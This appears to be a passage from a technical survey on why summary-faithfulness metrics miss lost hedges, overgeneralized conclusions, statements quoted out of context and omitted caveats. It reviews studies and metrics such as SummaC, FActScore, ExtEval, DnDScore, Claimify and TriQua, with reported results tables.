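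Generics also cause problems for metrics that look for a single supporting passage. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that in classical logic, a conclusion that follows from a set of sentences still follows when more sentences are added. But a generic supports only a default conclusion, which a caveat elsewhere in the source can cancel.

### Tests of NLI models

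SummaC and similar metrics have the same weaknesses as the NLI models they use. Researchers have tested such models on monotonicity since at least 2019, when the MED and HELP data sets appeared. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) reviews these and other early tests, and reports that NLI models rely heavily on shared words. This makes lost qualifiers hard to detect, because a sentence shortened by deletion shares all its words with the original. A model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment will correctly accept that "some patients with diabetes improved" entails "some patients improved", but it will also wrongly accept that "all patients with diabetes improved" entails "all patients improved".

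The people who label NLI data may make the same mistake. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* describes an everyday strategy of asking whether the second sentence expresses the same situation in more general words. This usually works in upward-entailing positions but can give the opposite of the right answer in downward-entailing ones. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls labels based on common judgments "entailment by democracy" and warns that a model can score well on them by copying flawed reasoning.

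*MorphNLI* (2025) cites several analyses in which neural NLI methods still failed on monotonicity and negation, and proposes checking in small steps. A program turns the first text into the second through a series of edits, an NLI model judges each edit, and the first verdict other than "entailment" becomes the answer. For B, one edit would remove "over 65" and another "in men", so the model would have to judge each deletion separately. MorphNLI beat other leading NLI models whenever the test data came from a different collection than the training data. However, each step still depends on a neural model that may misjudge the deletion.

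*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested how well a general language model, rather than an NLI model, interprets hedges. Gemini 2.5 Flash read 500 snippets of clinical text and rated how certain the writer was about a named condition, using five levels that ranged from definitely absent to something to check for. It chose the right level 78.4% of the time, with an F1 score of 94.6 for definite absence but 67.0 for "possible". Some of the errors may be due to the benchmark, because its published word lists put "possible" and "could be" under different levels.

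Smaller, older models seem worse at detecting changes in certainty. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) altered the certainty of texts in controlled ways and scored them with classifiers based on BERT, the model behind FactCC. The classifiers did not reliably detect the changes and gave nearly every text a high certainty score.

### Generalizations in summaries of research

Whether these weaknesses matter depends on how often summaries lose qualifiers. Peters and Chin-Yee had ten language models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek, write 4,900 summaries. The models wrote 4,300 summaries of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 summaries of 100 full medical articles.

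The coding scheme counted a conclusion as generalized if it did any of three things:

- It used a generic, as in "parental warmth is protective", instead of referring to the participants or a quantified group.
- It reported a result in the present tense.
- It recommended an action, such as a treatment or a policy.

Summaries of abstracts had about twice the odds of containing a generalized conclusion that the abstracts had. For the newer models, Peters and Chin-Yee used 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained one. This table shows how many percentage points higher the rate was in the summaries:

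| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

Asking for accuracy made generalized conclusions more common in every model that received both prompts except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across models, it raised the odds of such a conclusion by a factor of 1.90. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who think of a pink elephant when told not to, but they did not test this explanation.

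Experts had already summarized the full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, which allowed a comparison with human writers. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalized the conclusions. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had 4.85 times the experts' odds of a generalized conclusion. Press officers have more reason to exaggerate, so their summaries might have compared less well with the models' summaries.

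These rates include many mild cases. In the detailed counts for the four older models, the number of summaries with a newly generalized conclusion always equals the number that switched from past to present tense. A generic claim is in the present tense by definition, so a change of tense was probably enough for a summary to count as generalized. Changing "bariatric surgery was associated with" a lower cancer risk to "is associated with" breaks strict entailment but would mislead few readers.

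In one of the more serious cases, an abstract reported that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" without mentioning the doses, the placebo comparison or the 26-week period.

### Hedges in medical text and science news

Du and colleagues measured hedges directly, using a benchmark of 1,200 clinical documents, including discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. A rule-based program marked 9,184 hedging cues in them, each paired with a clinical finding, such as "possible" in "possible pneumonia". Two reviewers with medical backgrounds checked 891 of these pairs and judged 82% correct on average.

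Three models then summarized the documents for the next clinician. They did this once with a plain prompt and once with instructions that included not turning uncertain statements into definite ones. Among the findings that a summary mentioned at all, these are the percentages that kept the original level of certainty and the percentages that became definite statements:

| Model | Kept, plain prompt | Kept, told to preserve | Made definite, plain prompt | Made definite, told to preserve |
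|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.3 | 62.5 | 41.9 | 24.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.6 | 62.5 | 38.1 | 23.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44.4 | 56.2 | 37.9 | 29.3 |

Extra hedging was rare, at about 2% of the findings mentioned. Rewrites for patients preserved the level of certainty less often than summaries for clinicians. They kept it for 34% to 39% of findings by default and 43% to 48% with the instruction. This is worrying because patients are less able than clinicians to check a diagnosis that sounds definite.

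The table excludes findings that the summaries omitted. With the plain prompt, the summaries mentioned only 50% to 55% of the marked findings. Multiplying the two rates shows that about 23% of all marked findings reached the summary with the right level of certainty, compared with 33% to 42% with the extra instruction. Some of the omitted findings were probably minor.

The benchmark's figures are hard to read as a rate of lost hedges for two reasons. More than a third of the cues (3,233) are plain negations such as "no" and "denies", which express certainty, and Du and colleagues do not give separate summary results for them. They also describe how the program finds a condition in the summary, but not how it recognizes the hedge. If it uses the same word lists, a hedge reworded as an unlisted phrase, such as "we are not sure whether", would count as lost.

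Belem and colleagues compared whole sentences instead of matching words. They asked models to paraphrase scientific findings, rewrite them as news, and paraphrase or simplify sentences from radiology reports. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether the source or the rewrite sounded more certain, without being told which was which. Certainty changed in 46.1% of news rewrites by GPT-5.4, 55.7% by Claude Opus 4.7 and 69.5% by Gemini 3.5 Flash. It rose in 15.1%, 31.7% and 49.9% respectively, so GPT-5.4 lowered certainty more often than it raised it. By the same method, human-written news versions differed in certainty from their sources in only 23.9% of cases, though their writers had not been asked to preserve the meaning.

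Judgments of certainty are noisy. Agreement among the 129 human annotators who checked the method was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 mini matched the consensus better than the average annotator did, but the total share of changed outputs may still include many false alarms. Most of the five main models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. This imbalance is stronger evidence than that total, because random errors should produce about as many falls as rises.

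Repeated rewriting can add to the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one round of paraphrasing and 40% after five. In tasks using whole academic abstracts, including summarizing, 15% to 25% of the matched claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as decreases. Belem and colleagues treat the whole-document results as initial evidence because they had not checked that version of the method against human judgments.

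### Reports that draw on many sources

A claim based on several sources can leave out their limits even if each source supports part of it. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied AI agents that search the web and write reports with citations. They call a conclusion "smoothed" if it is stronger or broader than the cited evidence as a whole. To measure smoothing, they use one language-model agent to collect passages that support the conclusion and another to look for passages that limit or contradict it. A judge then compares the conclusion with both sets and scores the smoothing from 1 (none) to 5.

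Singha Roy and colleagues regard conclusions that score 3 or more as materially misleading. On questions from one of the four benchmarks, 27% of the conclusions by GPT Sol 5.6 scored that high, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates may be too high, because one human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more in a sample.

One report concluded that three techniques together would keep very large models fast. Its sources showed that each technique could save computation in some settings, but none had tested the combination. A metric that splits this conclusion into atomic claims may find support for each one. MiniCheck counts a claim as supported if a single document supports it, so caveats in the other sources would not affect the result. A perfect checker with all the documents would reject the conclusion, so this is another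 error that metrics miss in practice.

The agents had often never seen the missing qualifiers because they worked from search excerpts for most of the pages they cited. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of its cited pages, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%.

Hedges can also be lost before summarization, in the abstract itself. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly about 14,000 articles stated their main result in different sections. In six of eight journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion section and stronger in the abstract. No human ratings confirm this, but if it is right, a summary can be faithful to an abstract and still overstate what the full article supports, and no check against the abstract will reveal the overstatement.

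### Have the standard metrics been tested on these errors?

None of these studies reports how SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck or QAFactEval scored the distorted texts. Du and colleagues used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. The summaries scored 82% to 85% with the plain prompt and 85% to 86% with the instruction to preserve uncertainty. BERTScore therefore rose by about two points while preserved certainty rose by 12 to 19 points. This shows that BERTScore barely detects lost hedges, but BERTScore does not test entailment.

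*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) collected the error types used in earlier work on factual consistency. These include errors of negation, number, time and circumstance, but none specifically for a lost hedge, so researchers had little reason to look for one.

The case against the standard metrics thus rests on how they compute their scores, tests of NLI models, and the record of other detectors. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) sorts the errors that a prompted language model failed to detect into five categories, one of which is overgeneralization. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tested whether models answer only from the material they receive, and found that its judge had the most trouble with answers that overstated the material. For example, one source said that "most programmes" require a score of 6.5, but the answer gave 6.5 as the score needed.

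A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could delete "possible" from some sentences in the benchmark by Du and colleagues, delete words that can be safely dropped, such as "severe", from others, and check whether a metric's score falls only in the first group.

### Prompts, separate scores and labelled data

Prompts that name the problem seem to work better than general requests for accuracy. Belem and colleagues added instructions one at a time. Telling models to preserve the meaning and not to hallucinate reduced the number of changes but not the bias towards certainty. Telling them to preserve certainty made increases and decreases in certainty roughly equal. Even with all three instructions, certainty changed in 40.1% of paraphrases and 41.9% of news rewrites, compared with 50.6% and 64.3% without them.

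For research agents, instructions helped most when the agent also had the full text of its sources. With both, the share of materially smoothed conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for GPT Luna 5.6 and from 61% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 5. With instructions alone, the shares fell only to 26% and 44%, and with full text alone, to 23% and 51%. The reports grew by 30% to 40%, as expected, because qualifiers add length.

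Studies conflict on how temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, affects these errors. Peters and Chin-Yee found 76% lower odds of generalized conclusions at temperature 0 than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that certainty distortion was more common at temperature 0 than at 1. The studies used different models, tasks and measures, so neither result can safely be generalized.

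Scoring certainty separately keeps a lost hedge from being averaged out by dozens of well-supported words. Some checklists for language-model judges now do this, and the one in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has six questions on certainty. Counting hedges is not enough, however. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) summarized the transcripts of 74 Japanese medical videos and found that both tentative words and words expressing certainty became rarer. A detector missed one of 64 false videos when given the full transcripts and 32 when given the summaries. Wake and colleagues conclude that a simple increase in certainty does not explain those errors.

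Labelled examples of lost qualifiers could help developers train and test checkers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) plants errors in real scientific papers, with named categories for dropped qualifiers and conditions. In one example, a result that held "for several leptonic channels" loses those words and becomes a claim about all channels. In another, "the Schechter-like parametric model" becomes "the parametric model". A perfect entailment checker would reject the first change but accept the second, because a Schechter-like parametric model is still a parametric model. A data set for testing entailment checkers would need to label these two kinds of change separately.

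It would also need examples of harmless deletions, because strict checkers sometimes reject good claims. *Peerify* (2026) examined 150 cases in which automatic verifiers failed to classify a claim as fully supported by a scientific paper when it was. In 55.3% of them, the verifier required too much specific detail.

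## Statements taken out of context

A summarizer can copy a sentence or quotation word for word, including its hedges and conditions, and still change its meaning by leaving out the surrounding text. A metric can also change a statement's meaning this way when it splits a summary into short claims and checks each one alone.

### Sentences copied without their neighbours

Extractive summarizers copy whole sentences or clauses from the source. Because these programs add no words of their own, the developers of some faithfulness metrics assumed that extractive summaries must be faithful. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) tested this assumption on 1,600 summaries that 16 extractive systems produced from 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles. The systems are now mainly of historical interest, but any program that quotes its source can make the same errors.

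One article reports that most people who try to climb Mount Everest never reach the top, then adds, "But they do leave their trash. Thousands of pounds of it." The next sentence begins "That's why" and describes an Indian army team's plan to bring down at least 4,000 kilograms of waste. One system copied the sentence about failed climbs and the one about the Indian team but skipped the two between them, so in its summary the team seems to be collecting trash because so few climbers succeed.

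Zhang and colleagues sorted the errors into five types:

- Incorrect coreference: a word such as "she" or "that" refers to one thing in the source and another in the summary, as "that's why" does here.
- Incomplete coreference: such a word has no clear referent in the summary. If the source has Jack eating an orange and John eating an apple, "He eats an apple" is true of only one of them.
- Incorrect discourse: a linking word or a clause attaches to the wrong neighbour. A system that copied clauses put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", although the climbers died trying to reach the summit.
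- Incomplete discourse: a linking word has nothing to link to. One Everest summary opens with "But they do leave their trash".
- Other misleading information: the summary gives a wrong impression in some other way, for example through a very different overall sentiment.

| Error | Share of summaries | Does the source entail the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | 3.9% | no |
| Incomplete coreference | 15.4% | yes |
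| Incorrect discourse | 1.1% | no |
| Incomplete discourse | 10.7% | yes |
| Other misleading information | 4.9% | yes |
| At least one of the five | 30.3% | |

The last column follows the study's classification. Of the 484 summaries with errors, at most 81 had either of the two types that break entailment. At least 403, or about five in six, therefore had only errors that entailment-based metrics miss by definition.

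The "yes" for incomplete coreference is debatable, because "He eats an apple" is neither true nor false until we know who "he" is. Raters in the AIS trials would probably have called many of these summaries uninterpretable. Rashkin and colleagues found a 99.4% pass rate for copied sentences, but that figure excludes uninterpretable summaries, so dangling pronouns could still be common.

Two of the study's authors and two undergraduate researchers labeled the summaries, with two people reading each one. They resolved their disagreements about coreference and discourse, but counted a summary as misleading only if both readers thought so. There were 149 summaries (9.3%) that at least one reader found misleading, including 79 that both did.

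A system that copied the first three sentences of the article made the fewest errors, because those sentences usually belong together. Two "oracle" systems made the most errors. They could see the human-written summary and picked the source text that overlapped with it most. This often meant taking sentences from the middle of an article, where pronouns and linking words depend on what came before. Choosing the most important sentences can therefore lead to more of these errors.

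### ExtEval and the older metrics

Most entailment metrics compare one summary sentence at a time with the source, so a copied sentence finds its own original and passes. SummaC, which the study did not test, would give both sentences of the Everest summary a score close to 1. Zhang and colleagues measured how well four other metrics tracked the human labels. In this table, 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

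| Metric | Incorrect coreference | Incomplete coreference | Incorrect discourse | Incomplete discourse | Other misleading | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | −0.04 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| DAE (dependency arcs) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| QuestEval | 0.09 | 0.14 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| BERTScore | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
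| ExtEval | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.54 |

BERTScore performed best of the older metrics, although it measures similarity rather than entailment. QuestEval could in theory detect a pronoun with the wrong referent, because it uses the surrounding text to generate questions, but it rarely did.

ExtEval is the study's own metric. It adds up four parts, of which the first three are each 0 or 1:

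1. A program groups all the words that refer to the same thing, once in the source and once in the summary. If a word belongs to different groups in the two texts, the summary has an incorrect coreference.
2. If a group in the summary begins with a pronoun or a phrase like "the team", and the source had introduced the same thing earlier, the summary has an incomplete coreference.
3. If the summary includes a linking word such as "but" without the sentence it links to, or a clause without the one before it, the summary has a discourse error.
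4. A sentiment program rates every sentence from negative to positive. The difference between the average for the source and the average for the summary is the last part.

ExtEval's overall correlation of 0.54 is clearly higher than BERTScore's 0.37, but the test favoured ExtEval. The labels covered exactly the errors that ExtEval looks for, and the annotators worked with coloured highlights from the same coreference program that ExtEval uses. They were told not to trust the colours, but some of the program's judgments may still have influenced theirs. Even so, ExtEval found only 28 of 60 incorrect coreferences, with four false alarms. Replacing the faulty word with the first mention in the source corrected 16 of the 28.

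ExtEval fails on the misleading summaries, with a correlation of 0.04. Its sentiment part alone reached 0.14, so the other parts made it worse at this task, probably because a dangling pronoun adds a whole point, which outweighs a small shift in sentiment. Sentiment is also a poor indicator of many of these errors. For example, two annotators objected to a summary that could make readers think some football players and wrestlers had won a contest and eaten 13 pounds of steak, which is false but doesn't make the summary more positive or negative.

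### Language models that quote

ExtEval's coreference and discourse parts do not apply directly to summaries written in new words, the kind language models usually produce. Some later evaluations have categories for similar errors. In FineSurE, Song and colleagues ask the judging model to look for pronouns with a wrong or missing referent and for faulty links between statements. Their "out-of-context error", despite its name, is a statement that the source does not mention. *InFi-Check* (2026) creates test errors by swapping pronouns, such as changing "Gonzales was also indicted" to "She was also indicted". These pronoun and linking categories concern how the summary's own sentences fit together, so they would not cover a clear sentence that meant something different in the source.

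Even recent systems quote statements out of context. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) examined language-model answers with citations. When an answer consisted of verbatim quotations, the cited passages failed to support it only when they were quoted out of context. One user asked about the right to property in the Indian constitution, and the answer quoted a page as stating that it is a legal right but not a fundamental one. That is correct, but the page was an exam question, and the quoted words were one of the statements that students had to judge true or false. A program that searches for matching words would accept this citation, but a perfect checker would reject it because the page does not assert the statement.

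Opinions can lose their attribution in the same way. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, examined 30 unsupported statements from biographies by PerplexityAI, a search-based assistant, and found that five were subjective. One was that an actor's achievements would prove as heroic as the characters he played. Wikipedia quotes a named journalist saying this, but the assistant copied the words without attribution. Human annotators caught the error by reading Wikipedia's attribution.

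### How splitting a text removes its context

FActScore, the metric from that study, checks long texts in small pieces. A language model breaks the text into atomic claims, which Min and colleagues call atomic facts. A search program retrieves passages from a trusted source, in their case Wikipedia, and a second model decides whether these support each fact. For a text $y$ with the atomic facts $A_y$ and the trusted source $C$, the score is

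$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{I}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is not. A system's score is the average over all the texts it wrote, leaving out the times it declined to answer. FActScore therefore measures precision, with equal weight for every fact.

A single verdict per sentence would have been crude, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts. The automatic version came within two percentage points of human annotators' scores when it used the best variant for each system. Those scores are averages, so they can hide individual errors that cancel out.

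Splitting a text into separate claims can leave a claim with too little information to identify its subject. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a biography of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, which says that she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. When the claim is reduced to "Ann Jansson was a medallist", evidence about another woman of that name can support it, so the claim passes even though it is false of the footballer.

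The error is worse when only a pronoun remains to identify the subject. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that FActScore extracted "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. Many people have that film among their credits, so the extracted sentence does not identify Flaherty.

Metrics that compare a summary with a single source have less trouble with namesakes, but a source can still discuss several similar things. Suppose a report compares two drugs and finds that drug X caused serious bleeding and drug Y did not. A summary says, "Drug X cut strokes in men. It caused no serious bleeding." When the metric splits the summary into separate claims, "It caused no serious bleeding" matches the report's sentence about drug Y. A perfect checker would reject the full summary, so the metric misses the error because of the splitting.

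One remedy, D-FActScore from *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), groups atomic facts by paragraph and requires that the evidence for all facts in a group concern the same person or thing. The footballer's medal would then have to appear on the footballer's page. Most other remedies change the claims rather than how the evidence is chosen.

### Rewriting claims so that they stand alone

A program can add the missing context to each claim before checking it, by replacing "she" with a name, for example. This is decontextualization as a repair. Gunjal and Durrett set two criteria for a good rewrite, which they call a molecular fact. The first is decontextuality. If $I(c \mid x, r)$ is what claim $c$ means within the response $r$ to the prompt $x$, the rewritten claim $m$ has to mean the same by itself:

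$$I(m) = I(c \mid x, r)$$

This is close to the requirement for an explicature. The second criterion, minimality, chooses among the rewrites $\mathcal{M}$ that satisfy the first. The best is the one that the largest number of documents fully supports:

$$m^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{m \in \mathcal{M}} |\mathcal{E}(m)|$$

Here $\mathcal{E}(m)$ is the set of documents that support everything in $m$. "Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer" is better than a version that adds her date of birth and her club, because few documents that mention her would confirm those details.

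Adding too much context to a claim can make a metric count a supported fact as an error. If "The album was released in 2018" becomes "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018", a document that confirms the date but never calls the album a compilation no longer supports the claim. The metric then reports an error in the date, although only the added detail is unsupported. Gunjal and Durrett looked for such cases in 812 claims by generating documents that supported every fact except one of the added details. After human review, they estimated that needless additions could cause this problem for 1.7% of claims with SAFE's rewriting prompt and 9.6% with a simpler prompt. These shares are small, but one biography can contain dozens of claims.

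Adding too little costs more when names are ambiguous. The same study took 726 claims from biographies of people with namesakes and checked them with AlignScore. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and, for a supported claim, rested on a page about the right person:

| Form of the claim | Correct overall | Correct on unsupported claims | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
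| Atomic | 68.7% | 22.4% | 7.6 |
| Rewritten, SAFE prompt | 73.4% | 31.9% | 9.9 |
| Rewritten, molecular | 74.7% | 38.8% | 15.0 |
| Rewritten, simple prompt | 76.2% | 33.6% | 15.6 |

Every kind of rewriting helped. Molecular facts exposed false claims best, but AlignScore still accepted about three in five false claims. In a review of just 25 claims, people judged 52% of the molecular versions minimal and unambiguous, compared with 24% for SAFE and 16% for the simple prompt.

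VeriScore tries to avoid the problem by splitting text less finely. It prompts the model to extract claims with "all necessary modifiers", such as times, places and relative clauses, and gives it up to three preceding sentences and one following sentence as context. Human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of 360 comparisons. However, they were told to choose the list with the least unverifiable content, so the result is weak evidence of how well VeriScore preserves context.

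Adding context to a claim makes it unclear which part the checker should judge. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the checker both the short claim and a longer version with context. The checker uses the longer version to identify who "he" is, but judges only the short claim. This prevents a true claim from being rejected because the rewriter added a false detail. In one case, the short claim was that a Mexican wrestler began his career, and the rewriter had given him the real name of a different wrestler. FActScore rejected the rewritten claim, while DnDScore accepted the short one.

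Scores depend heavily on the method. For the same biographies by 12 language models, the average FActScore was 33.0% with atomic claims and 46.0% after rewriting. In a closer comparison, rewriting changed about 16% of claims from unsupported to supported, often by replacing a pronoun. It changed only about 3% from supported to unsupported, but those claims had passed because of evidence about someone else. For example, "She wrote for the school's newspaper" passed until the rewrite named the journalist Nikole Hannah-Jones and Wesleyan University. With DnDScore, only 0.5% of claims went from supported to unsupported. Wanner and colleagues argue from examples that the changes are improvements, but a higher score is not necessarily more accurate, and DnDScore may catch fewer claims that rely on evidence about someone else than plain rewriting does.

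Splitting and rewriting can also change what a claim says. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) warns that a text gets a misleadingly high score if the splitting model turns a false statement into a true one. Huang proposes scoring the splitting itself on whether the claims together entail the original text, whether the original entails each claim, and whether the claims avoid repeating one another. The first check would catch a splitter that dropped the words "in men" from a summary that included them. Huang's checking model was right 99% of the time on artificial examples like those it was trained on, but only 83% and 72% on two standard NLI datasets, so it may not work as well on other kinds of text.

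### When missing context changes the verdict

People often disagree about whether a claim has enough context. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) instead test whether adding context changes the outcome of the fact-check. In one of their examples, John Smith supported government regulations in a podcast on electric vehicles. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" seems complete, but a search might find Smith opposing the regulation of AI or healthcare and lead the checker to reject a claim that was true in its context. The claim "The court helped secure Bush's presidency" doesn't need more context, even though it never names the court, because any search will find the right one.

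The test compares a claim $C$ with $C_{\max}$, a version with as much context as a language model can add from the surrounding text. A program searches for evidence for each version separately, then checks whether each is supported and whether the evidence for the short version also supports the long one. This last check catches claims whose evidence doesn't support what the original sentence meant. For example, "Miller has been described as an architect" could be supported by a page about a designer of buildings, although the original sentence called Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies.

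Metropolitansky and Larson ran the test on claims from 396 chatbot answers, which they extracted with four methods, including their own, Claimify. DnD is the method that produces the paired claims for DnDScore. These are the results with Google searches, in percent:

| Effect of adding the missing context | Claimify | DnD | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful difference, or no context missing | 80.6 | 78.4 | 78.2 | 78.3 |
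| Both versions supported, but the short one by evidence that does not support the long one | 7.9 | 8.6 | 9.2 | 9.8 |
| Only the short version supported | 6.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| Only the long version supported | 5.0 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

Claimify leads by about two percentage points, but its lead over VeriScore was not statistically significant with Bing searches. More importantly, about one claim in five still fails the test, even though all four methods try to preserve context. In 6.5% to 7.4% of cases, a claim passes only because it lacks context. GPT-4o extracted the claims, wrote the longer versions and judged the evidence, so some of these differences may come from its own errors.

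Claimify also identifies sentences that could be read in more than one way and discards them if the surrounding text does not settle the meaning. This is sensible for fact-checking, but a metric built on Claimify would drop these sentences from a summary's score instead of penalizing them. For example, it would drop a sentence with a pronoun that could refer to either of two people, which is an incomplete coreference error.

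### TriQua

A claim that keeps all its modifiers can fail because of one wrong date, even if the rest is correct. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) stores the core of a claim as a triple of subject, relation and object, and each modifier as a separate labelled qualifier. The statement that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding overseas departments, becomes the triple ("France", "has population of", "64.5 million") with one qualifier for the year and another for the exclusion.

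The search and the checker receive the triple with its qualifiers, so the context stays attached. If the claim lacks support, the checker marks the faulty part. The triple and each qualifier then count as one unit, with repeated units counted once:

$$\text{TriQuaScore} = \frac{\text{supported units}}{\text{all units}}$$

If the year is wrong and everything else is right, the statement about France scores 2/3.

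Liu and colleagues compared TriQua with VeriScore and with RefChecker, which uses triples without qualifiers. The first two rows below concern 157 ChatGPT biographies with human scores, and the others concern answers to harder questions from LongFact:

| | RefChecker | VeriScore | TriQua |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human scores | 0.892 | 0.878 | 0.893 |
| Average error of the score | 0.085 | 0.090 | 0.082 |
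| Claims that stand alone | 91.3% | 98.0% | 95.4% |
| Claims that the original text entails | 92.9% | 97.0% | 98.5% |

TriQua had the lowest average error with all five language models in the study, but the margins were small. VeriScore's claims more often make sense on their own, but they are also somewhat more likely to contain something the original text does not support, a known drawback of adding context. Language models, rather than people, made the judgments in the last two rows.

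Partial credit can be too high when the truth of the core depends on a qualifier. If a summary of the drug trial said that drug X cut strokes by 20% in women, TriQua could count the triple as supported and only the qualifier "in women" as wrong. The sentence would score one half, although its claim about women is false.

Often the simplest way to avoid taking parts of a claim out of context is to check the claim whole. On a benchmark of short claims that come with their evidence, a language model had an F1 score of 86.2% when it checked each claim whole and 85.9% with TriQua. A smaller model scored 87.6% on whole claims and 83.5% with TriQua. Summary sentences are also short and come with a source, so splitting them may do little more than show more clearly where an error is.

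### Context that only the source contains

All these repairs take their context from the text under evaluation. They can identify which Ann Jansson a biography is about because that information appears elsewhere in the biography. Summary C ("Dr Lee said the trial 'proves the drug works'") omits the words "if you ignore women", which appear only in the source, so these repairs cannot recover them.

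A molecular rewrite of C could change "the drug" to "drug X" if the rest of the summary named it. VeriScore would keep all of C's modifiers, but these don't include the missing condition. TriQua would produce a triple in which Dr Lee says that the trial proves the drug works, with no qualifier for the condition. In Claimify's test, even the version with the most context would lack the condition, so the short and long versions would get the same verdict and C would count as having enough context.

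A rewriter also should not take the missing words from the source. A rewritten claim must mean the same thing as the summary's claim, and C does not include the condition that the drug works only if one ignores women. A rewriter that added this condition would correct the summary before checking it, and the metric would then give a passing score to a statement that is not in the summary.

The evidence given to the checker has to include the missing words. This is easy for C, because they are in the same sentence as the quoted words. If Dr Lee had added the condition in a separate sentence, SummaC could miss it, as it can miss any caveat outside the supporting sentence.

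How much such losses matter depends on what readers do with the summary. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had language models condense 300 management reports from the quarterly filings of large US companies and 297 transcripts of calls with investors, each to about 4% of its length. Two other models read either the original or the summary and decided whether the outlook was good, bad or neutral. With GPT-5.4-mini's summaries of the filings, the decision changed in 31.5% of cases, compared with 7.0% when the deciding models read the original again.

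Lee and colleagues also split the filings into atomic facts and labelled those that put a headline result in perspective, such as caveats, comparisons and offsetting losses. These context facts made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. Adding the missing context facts to the summaries restored the original decision in 37% of the cases where it had changed. Adding the same number of random or routine facts from the filing restored it in 16% to 19%, so the effect was not just due to longer summaries. The difference was smaller for the calls (33% against 19% to 27%), where the summaries had kept more of the context.

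This applies Claimify's test to the source by adding the missing context and checking whether the outcome changes. The study used language models as readers and measured whether their decisions changed, not whether the decisions were good. When a summary omits a fact that the source states in a separate sentence, the source may still entail the summary.

Asking the summarizer to keep the caveats and comparisons that readers need to interpret each point reduced the share of decisions that changed from 31.5% to 21.2% for filings and from 24.9% to 22.1% for calls. In a more elaborate method, two models wrote summaries under this instruction, then an AI agent searched the source wherever the summaries disagreed and chose the one that the source supported better. This reduced the shares to 19.5% and 19.9%, still about three times the rate from rereading the original.

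## What a summary implies without saying

Summary A reports that drug X cut strokes in men but mentions no side effects. Many readers will conclude that the trial found no serious ones, although no sentence in A states this. The philosopher H. P. Grice's account of how people reach such conclusions helps explain why entailment metrics miss them.

### Grice's account

Grice held that people in conversation generally follow a Cooperative Principle, which is to contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* lists four maxims that make this more specific:

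- Quality: make your contribution true, and do not convey what you believe false or unjustified.
- Quantity: be as informative as the conversation requires.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

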